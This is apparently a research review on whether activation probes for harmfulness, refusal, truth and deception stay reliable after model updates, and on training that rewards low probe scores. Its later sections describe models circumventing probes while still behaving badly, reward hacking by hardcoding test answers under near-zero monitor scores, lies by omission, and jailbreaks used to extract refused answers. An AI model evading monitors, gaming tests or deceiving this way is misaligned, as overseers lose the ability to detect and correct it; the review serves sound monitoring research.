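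One likely reason for the ridge result is that regression predicts values that vary less than the real ones. Suppose the harmless scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 1%, which puts it 2.33 standard deviations above the average. If realignment shrinks the spread of the scores by a fifth and leaves the average alone, the threshold is 2.91 standard deviations above the average and flags only 0.2%. The AUC doesn't change if the harmful scores shrink towards the same point by the same fraction.

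A developer who has kept some harmless prompts can easily reset the probe's threshold after an update. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 such prompts through the updated model and moved the threshold to the score that 1% of them exceeded. In nine comparisons, this brought the average false positive rate on other harmless prompts to between 0.98% and 1.02%, close to the 1% target. However, resetting the threshold can't improve how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. On the Mistral 7B chat model, for example, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 40% on the base model at the same false positive rate.

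Setting the threshold from live traffic is riskier, because the share of harmful prompts in it is unknown. Shire and Kim tried adjusting the threshold to keep the flagged share of traffic constant. When harmful prompts made up 1% of traffic before the update and 5% after it, recall fell to between 21% and 32%, because the extra harmful prompts pushed the threshold up.

The same stored prompts can also show whether the threshold needs resetting. Shire and Kim counted how many scored above the old threshold before and after each update, at many layers. Comparing these counts detected 94% of the cases in which the false positive rate on other prompts had at least doubled or halved, whereas a check based on Duan's AUC criteria detected 2%. The comparison raised no false alarm in 89% of the other cases.

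Bakker and Louizos tried to make probes less sensitive to updates by describing each activation by its angles to the activations of a set of anchor prompts. Their best version combines six layers before computing the angles. After refusal fine-tuning, it lost 0.033 to 0.042 AUC on Qwen2.5 3B, compared with 0.080 to 0.098 for ordinary probes. On the 7B model, it lost at most 0.012. If an update rotates the activations, the angles stay the same only if the anchors rotate too, but these probes kept the anchor activations from the original model. Recomputing the anchors in the updated model didn't reliably help and sometimes made the probes worse. On the 7B model, anchored probes on single layers did worse than ordinary ones, so the advantage may come mostly from combining layers, but the comparison includes no ordinary probe on all six layers to test this.

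### Predicting which probes will fail

A developer with many probes may want to know which to check first. Duan trained predictors to estimate each cell's change in AUC from information available before anyone tests the updated model, including the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and geometric measures such as the distance between the class averages.

Probes for private data tend to fail and quantisation tends not to break probes, so even a table of past averages gives a good forecast. Duan therefore compared the learned predictors with eight such tables. Duan scored each by the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, which is 1 if the order is exactly right and 0 if the two are unrelated. Each test held out part of the benchmark from the training data.

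| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One property | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |

Duan had required a difference of at least 0.05 in at least two of the four tests, and the predictor achieved it in three. The result for an unseen property is close enough to 0.05 that selection could explain it, since the learned method had more configurations to choose from than the lookup method.

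The predictor fell short of the margin when tested on an unseen model, the test that matters most to anyone whose model isn't in the benchmark. With only two models, it had to learn from one and predict the other. Still, the lookup table from one model gave a correlation of 0.643 on the other, so the two models shared much of the pattern of failures. When only 30% of the cells could be checked, the learned predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives. Duan recommends using it to decide the order of checks, but says it must not replace them.

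### Why probes survived distillation

Duan's results seem to conflict with those of Tsatsos, whose harmfulness probes kept their accuracy after distillation and instruction tuning. This is surprising because distillation is a much larger intervention than training a small adapter. Results from other studies of large updates are consistent with Tsatsos's. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, probes trained on the base version of Mistral 7B to distinguish true from false statements about cities were 95.8% accurate on the instruction-tuned version. Probes trained on the instruction-tuned version itself were 95.9% accurate.

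The two studies differ in at least five ways:

| | Duan | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Small adapters on chat models | Distillation or instruction tuning of base models |
| Property | Four, including private data | Harmfulness, on XSTest |
| Layer | Six fixed layers | The best layer on the training prompts |
| Tokens | The last one | The average of the last eight |
| Input | Chat template | Raw text |

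The two studies conflict partly because they chose different properties to probe. Both used XSTest, and both found the probes trained on it stable. But Bakker and Louizos also trained probes on XSTest, and these lost an average of 0.05 to 0.10 AUC across the layers after fine-tuning on 256 or 512 refusal examples. Duan used different fine-tuning data and reports medians, which are less sensitive to a few bad layers than averages are.

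Harmfulness probes also gave different results on the same dataset. In Duan's benchmark, at least half of the fine-tuned cells for WildGuardMix had a big drop. In Shire and Kim's comparisons of released models, 11 of which used WildGuardMix, the AUC hardly changed. LoRA alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because none of Shire and Kim's nine LoRA fine-tunes made a harmfulness probe stale at the layer they had selected.

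Layer choice probably explains little. Tsatsos also tested a simpler probe at every layer of every model, and the largest loss was 0.030 AUC. Shire and Kim found large drops or operational failures at only 2 of 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. The chat template alone isn't a good explanation either, since most of their WildGuardMix comparisons used one.

That makes the choice of tokens a more likely explanation. Shire and Kim averaged over all tokens of the prompt or the user's message, and Tsatsos averaged across eight tokens, but Duan's probes read only the last token of the template, right before the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at that token reflect the coming response more than the harmfulness of the request. Fine-tuning on new responses could well change these activations more than those at the request's tokens. Duan also tried probes on the response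 in 12 cells, where they lost 0.082 AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt, which fits this explanation.

The amount of training data could matter too. Shire and Kim trained each probe on 3,200 prompts, while Duan used at most about 600. A probe trained on fewer examples is more likely to rely on accidental features that an update can remove. One could separate the two explanations by training a last-token probe and a prompt-average probe on 600 examples, training another of each on 3,200, and testing all four on the same fine-tuned models.

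## When fine-tuning changes the behaviour but not what the probe reads

Most studies of model updates score their probes against prompt labels, which fine-tuning can't change. A probe can therefore keep its AUC through an update, or regain it after retraining, even if it no longer predicts what the model does.

### Misread signals and broken links

Suppose a harmfulness probe predicts refusals well because the model refuses most harmful requests. Fine-tuning can make these predictions unreliable in two ways. It may move the harmfulness signal to another direction, so that the frozen probe no longer measures it correctly, although the model still refuses the requests it represents as harmful. Or it may leave the signal in place but make the model answer requests it represents as harmful.

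| Test on the updated model | Misread signal | Broken link |
|---|---|---|
| Old probe against prompt labels | AUC falls | AUC unchanged |
| Old probe against behaviour labels | AUC falls | AUC falls |
| New probe, trained on prompt labels, against prompt labels | AUC recovers | AUC unchanged |
| New probe, trained on prompt labels, against behaviour labels | AUC recovers | AUC stays low |

Retraining on prompt labels fixes a probe that misreads the signal. If fine-tuning has broken the link between that signal and refusal, the retrained probe will have an excellent AUC on prompt labels but predict refusal no better than the old one did. Only tests against behaviour labels reveal this problem.

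For example, suppose again that we have a perfect harm detector and 1,000 requests, half of them harmful. The model refuses 20 of the harmless requests both before and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning reduces the number of harmful requests it refuses.

| Harmful requests refused, of 500 | AUC for harmfulness | AUC for refusal | Share of flagged requests that the model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
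| 480 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 96% |
| 250 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 20% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 4% |

The AUC for refusal falls fairly slowly, because most of the requests the model still refuses are harmful. But by the time it refuses only 100 harmful requests, it answers four out of five of the requests that the probe scores highly.

Realignment maps each of the updated model's activations to the old model's activation for the same prompt. This can cause even a probe trained on behaviour labels to miss a change in behaviour. If the old model refused a request that the updated model answers, a perfect realignment gives the probe the old activation, so the probe predicts a refusal. As the realignment becomes more accurate, the probe's predictions get closer to what the old model would have done.

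### Models tuned to accept harmful requests

Zhao and colleagues found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal at two token positions. They also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models then accepted harmful requests that were not in the training data, but the average harmfulness score of these requests hardly changed, even with 400 examples.

Fine-tuning seems to have broken the link between the harmfulness signal and refusal. A missing signal could explain why the original models accept some harmful requests, but not why the tuned models accept requests whose average score is about the same as before.

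The probe should still detect harmful requests after this kind of fine-tuning, so Zhao and colleagues propose using it as a safeguard. But if it is used to predict whether the model will refuse, it is now wrong about exactly the requests that the tuning affected.

The evidence for the first consequence is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues report the average score of harmful requests, but not whether the scores of harmless requests changed, and a detector has to keep those low. They also don't say whether they recomputed the harmful and harmless averages behind the score in each tuned model. If they did, the experiment is closer to a test of a new probe than of a frozen one. Finally, we can't infer the effect of a much longer fine-tune from a narrow one on a few hundred examples.

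At best, the detector also stays only as good as it was before fine-tuning. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chat model, the versions built on Llama 3 and Qwen2 caught about a third of unsafe messages and flagged 17% to 20% of safe ones. These rates correspond to a class separation of about 0.5 for Llama 3 and 0.4 for Qwen2, compared with 1.4 for Llama Guard 3. On another moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version caught 20% to 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding around 50 examples from that dataset raised this to between 83% and 95%, but Zhao and colleagues report results only for harmful texts, so these figures would not show any increase in false alarms.

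A probe at the end of the chat template may miss the change, even though activations there reflect the response more than the request. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues took the average activation at that token for harmful requests that a tuned model now accepts, and subtracted the average for accepted harmless requests. Steering with this difference still produced high refusal rates on harmless requests, though the effect weakened slightly as the number of tuning examples grew.

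So harmful requests still differ from harmless ones along a direction that can produce refusals, even when the tuned model accepts both. This seems paradoxical, because the harmful requests already contain that difference, on average, at the last token, and the model still accepts them. Steering may produce refusals because it usually adds the vector at many tokens, which is a larger intervention than a difference at one. A refusal probe that reads this direction might keep giving harmful requests high scores after the refusals have stopped, but this is a guess, because Zhao and colleagues don't report the scores of such a probe.

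### What the refusal probe in Duan's benchmark measures

The refusal probes in Duan's benchmark lost the least accuracy of the four kinds, and Duan concludes that retraining a behaviour does not necessarily make its probe stale. However, the AUC for these probes is calculated using XSTest's prompt labels, so the same probe scores would give the same AUC whether the updated model refused every prompt or none.

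The result does show that the fine-tuned models still represent the difference between unsafe and safe prompts in a way that the old probe can read, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' experiment. But in that experiment, the harmfulness signal stayed stable while the models refused far less often, so a probe's stability on XSTest labels is no evidence that it tracks refusal. The accuracy that new probes recovered in Duan's tests likewise leaves open whether the surviving signal still predicts the response.

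A drop in probe accuracy is just as hard to interpret. The XSTest probes of Bakker and Louizos lost accuracy after refusal fine-tuning, but that accuracy was measured against prompt labels, so it could have fallen because the harmfulness signal in the activations moved while the model's refusals stayed the same.

Behaviour labels for both versions of the model would show whether the probe tracks refusal. One could sample several responses to each XSTest prompt from both models and select the prompts that the original mostly refused and the fine-tuned model mostly answered. Both models receive the same prompts, so wording can't explain the change in behaviour. If the probe tracks refusal, the scores of these prompts should fall. Because fine-tuning may shift every score, they should also fall by more than the scores of prompts that had similar original scores but whose responses didn't change.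 A convincing comparison would probably need more prompts than Duan's small XSTest split contains.

### Answers that a tuned model refuses to give

Fine-tuning can also stop a model from stating information that it still represents. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied questions that chat models often refuse, such as the average IQ in a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. Many of these questions have no reliable answer, but the researchers only wanted to know which number each model would give. They used two jailbreaks to get these numbers from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 6B.

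They then gave each model the neutral sentence "This document describes [country or occupation]" and recorded the activation at the last token. A linear probe predicted the jailbroken answer from this activation, although the sentence doesn't mention IQ or drugs. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between predictions and answers was around 0.7 for most attributes and above 0.9 for some. The correlations for the smaller models were lower, but many were still around 0.6.

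To find out whether these representations predate the refusals, Shrivastava and Holtzman trained probes on the base models, which answer the questions without a jailbreak. They then applied the probes to the chat models' activations without retraining them, and compared the predictions with the chat models' jailbroken answers. For many attributes of countries and occupations, the base-model probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat model. They did much worse for political figures and invented personal names, where probes trained on the chat model often did poorly too.

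Where the transfer worked, the old probe still read its signal, but the signal no longer led to the same response. A high predicted number went with a high stated number in the base model, but in the chat model it usually came before a refusal, unless someone used a jailbreak. Testing the probe against the chat model's ordinary answers would leave almost nothing to compare it with, while testing it against jailbroken answers would make it look as if little had changed.

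These correlations make the probes look somewhat better than they are. Shrivastava and Holtzman report the correlation from the best layer, and a correlation, like an AUC, stays the same if an update shifts or stretches all the predictions. A probe could also do well by reading a related property that the model's answers depend on, such as a country's wealth. Some of the answer also seems to come from the jailbreak itself. With the jailbreak that begins with five worked examples, probes that read the jailbreak prompt's activations had correlations more than 0.1 higher in nearly all cases.

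Shrivastava and Holtzman argue that the refused information is not just a leftover, because it also correlates with other outputs. They asked the chat models to compare up to 15,000 pairs, such as two countries' levels of income inequality, and turned the choices into a ranking. In Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and this ranking was above 0.7 for two attributes of occupations, IQ and the percentage of women. The comparisons again required a jailbreak, so they aren't evidence about what the model does in ordinary use. They also don't show that the model used the direction the probe reads.

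### A frozen truth probe and changed beliefs

If a model's beliefs change, a truth probe's scores should change with them. A drop in scores is therefore hard to interpret, because it can also happen when a frozen probe misreads the updated activations. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues faced this problem in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (2026) when they studied synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated articles, letters and reports that describe an invented state of affairs, until the model answers as if it were true.

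Their documents were about a fictional company and its AI model. Chat models trained on them also began to treat unrelated invented things as real, which Nutter and colleagues call reality drift. They found less drift when they trained the adapter on the base model and then added it to the chat model, which they call grafting.

They measured reality drift in two ways. First, they asked the model, for instance, whether Tavoxidine (an invented name) is real or fictional, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. Second, they trained a truth probe on the unmodified chat model's activations for 1,600 true and false statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts. They then froze the probe and applied it to the fine-tuned models, using statements that said, for example, that a given thing exists in the real world or is fictional.

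As a control, they also applied the frozen probe to true and false statements unrelated to these names. Training on the documents should not change whether the model treats a Spanish translation as correct, so a loss of accuracy on these statements suggests that the probe reads the new activations less well. The gaps in this table are average estimates for real things minus those for made-up ones, in percentage points. The first AUC column compares real things with made-up and well-known fictional ones.

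| Model | Gap in answers | Gap in probe estimates | AUC, real or not | AUC, unrelated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, unmodified | 87 | 30 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 14B, trained directly | 31 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 14B, grafted | 70 | 19 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, unmodified | 78 | 29 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained directly | 23 | 11 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, grafted | 66 | 21 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

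In the directly trained Qwen model, the probe's AUC on unrelated statements fell from 0.98 to 0.90. Nutter and colleagues take this control to show that the probe stays accurate across the fine-tuned models, but by the bell-curve conversion it kept only about 63% of its class separation. The share is nearly the same with two other system prompts. If the probe had lost the same share on statements about what exists, its AUC there would have fallen from 0.84 to about 0.74, but it fell to 0.65. A moved readout could therefore account for roughly half of that drop. The rest is specific to statements about what exists, which is what one would expect if the model's belief had changed.

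The control may also be too easy. On the unmodified models, the probe's AUC is 1.000 on both the plain statements and its training data, so the researchers may have reused the training statements. When they trained the Qwen probe on three kinds of statement and tested it on the fourth, the mean AUC was 0.947.

The average estimates give another reason for caution. In the directly trained Qwen model's answers, the probability that something was real stayed at about 91% for real things but rose from 6% to 60% for made-up ones. The probe's estimates fell from 76% to 60% for real things and rose from 45% to 50% for made-up ones. Both moved towards 50%, as they would if the probe were picking up less of its signal. A uniform shift in the scores wouldn't explain this well, because half of the test statements affirm that something is real and half deny it, so the shift would mostly cancel out.

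In Llama, the frozen probe's ranking of real and made-up things hardly changed, although the model's answers did. This doesn't prove that the model kept its old beliefs. In a subsample, the average probability that a made-up thing was real, based on the model's answers, rose from 21% to 71%, but real things were still higher, at 93%. An AUC measures only the ranking, so it can miss such a change completely. The answers are therefore the best evidence for reality drift, and the frozen probe only partly supports them.

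A more direct test would be to train a new truth probe on unrelated statements in the fine-tuned model and apply it to the made-up names. If the new probe restores the old gap, fine-tuning had moved the readout. If the gap stays small, the model now represents these names more like real ones. The training data should exclude the names, because a probe trained to separate real names from invented ones could use any difference between them, such as how often they appear in ordinary text. This would hide a changed belief, just as retraining on prompt labels hides a broken link.

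### Whether the behaviour needs the direction

Researchers often support a probe by steering with its direction. If adding the direction makes the model refuse, it is sufficient to cause refusal, at least in that amount. This doesn't show that the model's ordinary refusals depend on it. To test whether they need the direction, one removes it and checks whether the refusals stop. Removing w from an activation x means subtracting the part of x that lies along w:

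x − (w·x / |w|²) w.

A direction that passes the steering test can still fail the removal test. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The model refuses whenever the first is above 0.5, and the second measures how formal the prompt is. Refused prompts in the training data happen to be formal. Their average activation is (1, 3), while the average for answered prompts is (0, 0), so the difference between the averages is w = (1, 3). Adding w to the average activation for answered prompts gives (1, 3), which makes the model refuse, so w passes the steering test.

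Suppose the model refuses an informal prompt with activation (1, 0). Removing w leaves (0.9, −0.3), and the model still refuses, because the first coordinate, which determines refusal, has fallen by only a tenth. A probe on w also misses this refusal, because the prompt scores 1 and the threshold halfway between the training groups is 5. A formal prompt that the model answers, with activation (0, 3), scores 9 and causes a false alarm. In this example, the removal test reveals an accidental feature that the steering test doesn't.

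Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction passed both tests, whereas the direction that Goel and colleagues removed from Phi mattered mainly for explicit refusals. The evidence is weaker for the two harder cases above. Shrivastava and Holtzman claim that models use the refused information. They could test this by removing the probe's direction and repeating the pairwise comparisons. If the rankings stayed the same, the correlation would be weak evidence that models use the information.

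Either result of the removal test can be misleading. If refusals continue, the model may have a second route to refusal, or later layers may rebuild the missing signal. If they stop, the removal may simply have damaged the model, so removing a random direction of the same size is a useful control. Even if refusals stop only when the tested direction is removed, that doesn't show that the direction represents the decision to refuse. Refusals of harmful requests may well depend on the harmfulness signal, because the model has to recognise the harm first, but a probe on that signal still gives the wrong prediction when the model recognises the harm and answers anyway.

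A probe can track a behaviour without passing the test, but passing gives a reason to expect the connection to hold on new prompts, because the behaviour depends on the direction. The result applies only to the weights the researchers tested. Fine-tuning can change how later layers respond to a direction while leaving the direction itself intact, so they have to repeat the test after an update. If the updated model hardly refuses anything, it produces too few refusals for a removal test.

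## What happens when training rewards a low probe score

An ordinary test shows how a probe's score relates to a behaviour in a model not trained to lower that score. Once a developer rewards low scores on a deception probe, training favours any weight change that lowers the score, whether or not it makes the model more honest. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

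Suppose that a model lies in 40% of its answers, and that its lies score 3 on average and its honest answers 0. Training then lowers the average score from 1.2 to 0.3. Very different changes could produce this result:

| | Share of lies | Average score, lies | Average score, honest answers | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| The model lies less | 10% | 3 | 0 | 0.3 |
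| Activations for lies move closer to those for honest answers | 40% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.3 |
| All activations shift | 40% | 2.1 | −0.9 | 0.3 |

Training that rewards a low probe score makes the model more honest only if the model lies less. If the score falls while the lying continues, the change is obfuscation. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, prefer the term "circumvention", because "obfuscation" may suggest that the model intends to hide something, and training can produce it without any such intention. A model can also start to write lies of a kind that the probe was never good at detecting. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, call this an obfuscated policy, as opposed to obfuscated activations.

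Hollinsworth and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers optimised models to keep an unwanted behaviour without a monitor of their activations detecting it. This shows that the link between score and behaviour can be broken, but it is not evidence that ordinary training breaks it, because the researchers optimised for that result.

Training can make a probe less accurate even when the probe is not part of the reward. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), for example, a frozen probe lost more accuracy during reinforcement learning on code than probes refitted at each step. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a frozen probe still separated the cases after reinforcement learning had left the models giving the same verdict every time, so the probe no longer predicted their output.

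### Frozen, updated and retrained probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) used probes as the only signal for making models safer. Two of its models comply with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal direction, and Mistral 7B v0.1, which has no built-in safeguards. The researchers trained probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign responses from the BeaverTails dataset. In each of 50 steps, the model answered 16 prompts, the probe scored every answer token, and training adjusted the model's weights to lower the scores. A penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary instructions.

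The researchers compared frozen probes, probes updated after every step, and probes retrained from scratch after every step. Updating and retraining required no new labels, because they could run the same 1,500 responses through the current model and record the new activations.

Training against frozen probes lowered the scores as far as intended, but the models still helped with harmful requests. Their average score on StrongREJECT, which grades from 0 to 1 how much a response helps with such a request, stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe. The activations for harmful and benign text had shifted in the same direction, until the harmful text scored below the frozen threshold. A new linear probe could still separate the two about as well as before training, with an AUC of 0.88 on Mistral (0.88 before) and 0.90 on Llama (0.89 before).

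Updating the probes reduced harmfulness substantially, and retraining them from scratch worked about as well. Suppose that harmful text scores 2 on average and benign text −2, and that training lowers every score by 5. A probe with its threshold frozen at zero no longer flags anything. An updated probe moves its threshold to −5, halfway between the shifted classes, so harmful text is again 2 above it. Lowering every score equally then no longer increases the reward, and the model has to change what it writes. By the end, some updated probes were at an angle of about 90° to the original, so an auditor of the finished model would need to train a new probe or at least retest the old one.

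The models became less harmful, although explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their responses to harmful prompts. Many other responses only appeared to comply, or were disrupted text, especially on Mistral. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, for example, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A developer would have thought the training had failed if they counted refusals, and would have missed the disrupted text if they looked only at probe scores.

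Across all three methods, new linear probes had AUCs between 0.84 and 0.90, which Libon and colleagues take as evidence that the models can still be monitored. But these AUCs come from BeaverTails responses, which the trained models did not write. They show that the models still represent the difference between harmful and benign text, but they don't measure how well a probe would detect the trained models' own harmful answers. In one of the harmless recipes, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". This is consistent with the model still representing harm, but a probe that only detected alarming words could also score "bomb" highly.

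The researchers also trained Qwen3 14B against dishonesty probes, using examples in which a model had been told to deceive. They measured honesty on 100 prompts from MASK.

| Updated detector | Honesty on MASK |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.47 |
| One linear probe | 0.63 |
| Several non-linear probes | 0.70 |
| Several linear probes | 0.75 |

With 100 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.1. The gains are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose which version of each trained model to report partly by its honesty on these prompts. Still, the larger gains are probably too big to be due to chance alone, and the responses stayed coherent. New probes distinguished instructed lies from honest answers almost perfectly, but on MASK, where honesty improved, their AUC was only about 0.7, much the same as before training.

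### A lie detector that only labels training data

Hollinsworth and colleagues used their lie detector less directly in training, only to decide which of two simulated judges should assess each response in a set of truthful and deceptive pairs. A careful judge, which preferred the truth, assessed the responses the detector flagged, and a cheap judge, which preferred a plausible lie, assessed the rest. The researchers used the judges' preferences to train a reward model, a network that predicts which responses the judges like. They then used reinforcement learning to train the chat model to earn high predicted rewards.

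In the simulation, the truth beats a detected lie 88% of the time but an undetected one only 27% of the time. If the detector catches a share p of the lies, the truth wins in

0.88p + 0.27(1 − p)

of the pairs, which exceeds one half once p is above about 38%. That is not enough to ensure honesty, because the reward model can learn that the judges like one kind of lie and dislike the other. A detector that catches 99% of lies leaves few examples from which to learn this. The results fit this account: the more lies the detector caught, the less the reward models favoured undetected lies over honest answers.

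At that setting, undetected lies made up 34% of responses from the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, and 14% from the largest, with 405 billion. The larger models also lied less to begin with, so their advantage doesn't come only from the method. In most of the researchers' comparisons, the rate of undetected lies before reinforcement learning predicted the final rate about as well as the reward model's preferences did.

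The detector's probe read the original model's activations, even when it scored answers from the trained model. To check whether this caused it to miss lies, the researchers trained and tested a new probe on the trained model's activations, using models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and three random seeds. The rates of undetected lies stayed the same within the margin of error, so a new probe could not easily catch the lies that the original probe missed. The researchers did not test the original probe on the trained model's activations, so the check doesn't show whether it would have been less accurate on them.

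Some of the remaining lies are omissions. In one example, an activist called Sarah asks how plans for a protest are going. The model has information that her personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. Its answer mentions police patrols and counter-protesters but not the leak, and the detector scores it 0.0009, where 1 means a certain lie. A truthful answer to the same question scored 0.0043.

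### Why the outcomes differ

A probe score can affect training in two ways. Answers with low scores can earn more reward, which makes them more likely. The training algorithm can also calculate how each weight affects the score and adjust the weights to lower it, which can change an answer's score without changing its text. Libon and colleagues trained their models in this second way, so a shift in the activations was enough to lower a frozen probe's score. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not. Their detector read the original model, so its score depended only on the text, and the trained model could lower it only by writing something different.

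Fel and colleagues returned to the harmlessness experiment with a detector that ran on a frozen copy of the original model and was used only as a reward. At the same level of general ability, the resulting models were less harmful and easier to monitor than those trained with the updated probes.

| Training signal | Activations the probe reads | Can a shift in the trained model's activations lower the score? | Behaviour after training |
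|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe, Libon and colleagues | The model in training | Yes | Still often harmful |
| Updated probe, Libon and colleagues | The model in training | Yes, until the next update | Much less harmful |
| Labels from a frozen detector, Hollinsworth and colleagues | The original model | No | Mostly honest if the detector catches nearly all lies |
| Reward from a frozen detector, Fel and colleagues | A copy of the original model | No | Less harmful than with updated probes |

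So a frozen probe can be a good training signal if it reads activations from a frozen model. But the studies also differ in their training algorithms, their data and their limits on how far the trained model may move from its starting point, and these differences could also explain the results.

A probe can also stop working even when training has corrected the behaviour. When Fel and colleagues trained a model not to cheat on tasks and adjusted its weights directly to lower the probe's score, cheating fell, but the original probe lost much of its accuracy. Refitting a linear probe restored that accuracy. In most of their settings, refitted probes could still detect the property, and the original probe stayed largely reliable when training used its score only as a reward.

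The evidence on rewards is mixed. Taufeeque and colleagues found that activations drifted during reinforcement learning with or without a probe penalty, and that the penalty itself encouraged only deceptive text that the detector missed. Combining a strong penalty with a strong constraint to stay close to the original model reliably produced honest models. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a penalty alone could shift the activations of one small model. Leaving flagged answers out of training did not shift them, but unwanted behaviour could persist with either method.

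Leaving the probe out of training doesn't necessarily protect it either. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared training on preferences from probes with training on preferences from a separate toxicity classifier. Toxicity remained much easier to detect in the activations after training with the probes than after training with the classifier. This advantage did not appear with supervised fine-tuning in place of preference training.

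### Near-zero scores and independent measurement

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, show that a low probe score can be weak evidence about the result of training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to solve programming problems, each with one visible test and two hidden ones. A program that just hardcodes the answer to the visible test passes it but fails at least one hidden test, and they counted such programs as hacks.

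Two of Zhou and Tao's monitors cut the model's reasoning short, make it answer immediately, and check how often that answer matches its final one. One does this at five points in the reasoning and the other at one. Early commitment counts as suspicious because the hack is available before the model has done any real work on the problem. The third monitor is an activation probe. They ran each monitor three times, changing only the random seed.

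| Monitor used in training | Hacks, run 1 | Hacks, run 2 | Hacks, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early commitment, five points | 16% | 94% | 88% |
| Early commitment, one point | 93% | 13% | 9% |
| Activation probe | 95% | 97% | 96% |

Both commitment monitors had a median score of zero at the end of all six of their runs, even though the share of hacks ranged from 9% to 94%. The mean was no more reliable. Among the single-point runs, the one with by far the most hacks had the lowest mean. These monitors measure when the model settles on an answer, so a hack it settles on late can get the same score as an honest program.

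The activation probe failed for a different reason. Before training, it read the activation at the end of the code and distinguished hacks from honest programs with an AUC of 0.775. During training, it read a later token, after an added question about whether the model had been truthful. Its score was around a billionth from the first recorded step, so training could not have caused the fall. The cause was a distribution shift in the token position, not obfuscation, but someone who saw only the scores could have mistaken it for success. Three runs per monitor are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, but they show that a model can hack almost constantly while its score is near zero.

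Zhou and Tao could distinguish the runs because the hidden tests measured the behaviour without using the monitor. Lies have no such test, and training can also make them harder for a judge to recognise. Hollinsworth and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge with two sets of instructions, which gave deception rates 6.5 percentage points apart for the original Llama 3.1 8B. For a version trained with a detector that caught only about 70% of lies, the rates were 57.5% and 74.0%, a gap of 16.5 points. A person read the 33 responses from the trained model on which the labels differed and agreed with the stricter instructions in 28 cases. Many of the disputed responses misled by omission.

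People should check a random sample of answers as well as those the probe flags, because obfuscation removes lies from the flagged group. If the reviewers recognise lies reliably and find none in 300 random answers, they can be 95% confident that the model lies in no more than about 1% of similar cases, whatever has happened to its activations. They need new answers for each check, and their verdicts should not be used to calculate the reward or to choose between versions of the model. Otherwise, training or selection can start to favour lies that the reviewers miss.

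## What a probe adds to a model's own prediction of its behaviour

In the lock-picking example from the first section, a model predicts that it would refuse, and an auditor wants to know whether to believe it. A probe helps only if the auditor can predict the response more accurately with both its score and the model's prediction than with the model's prediction alone. If such predictions are nearly always correct, a probe can add little, so the first step is to measure their accuracy.

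### How well models predict their own refusals

Gondil tested this with 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, each in three wordings. The requests ranged from safe questions (level 1) to clearly harmful ones (level 5). Each model first predicted whether it would refuse, and rated its confidence and the harmfulness of the request. It then received the request in a new conversation. An automated classifier judged the response and counted partial refusals as refusals. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, grouped by how often the model refused the request.

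| Model | All requests | Refused 0–20% of the time | Refused 20–40% | Refused 60–80% | Refused 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 98.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 96.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 96.4 | 66.0 | 69.1 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0 | 68.7 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 98.9 |

Overall accuracy was between 80.0% and 95.7%, but only 56% to 79% on requests that a model refused in one or two of the three wordings. Someone who knew the model's more common response to each of these requests, and always predicted it, would be right two thirds of the time. The Claude models did somewhat better than that, GPT-5.2 did about the same, and Llama did no better. Three responses can only give a refusal rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the experiment could hardly have found rates between 40% and 60%. The near absence of such rates is therefore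 weak support for Gondil's conclusion that the models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous.

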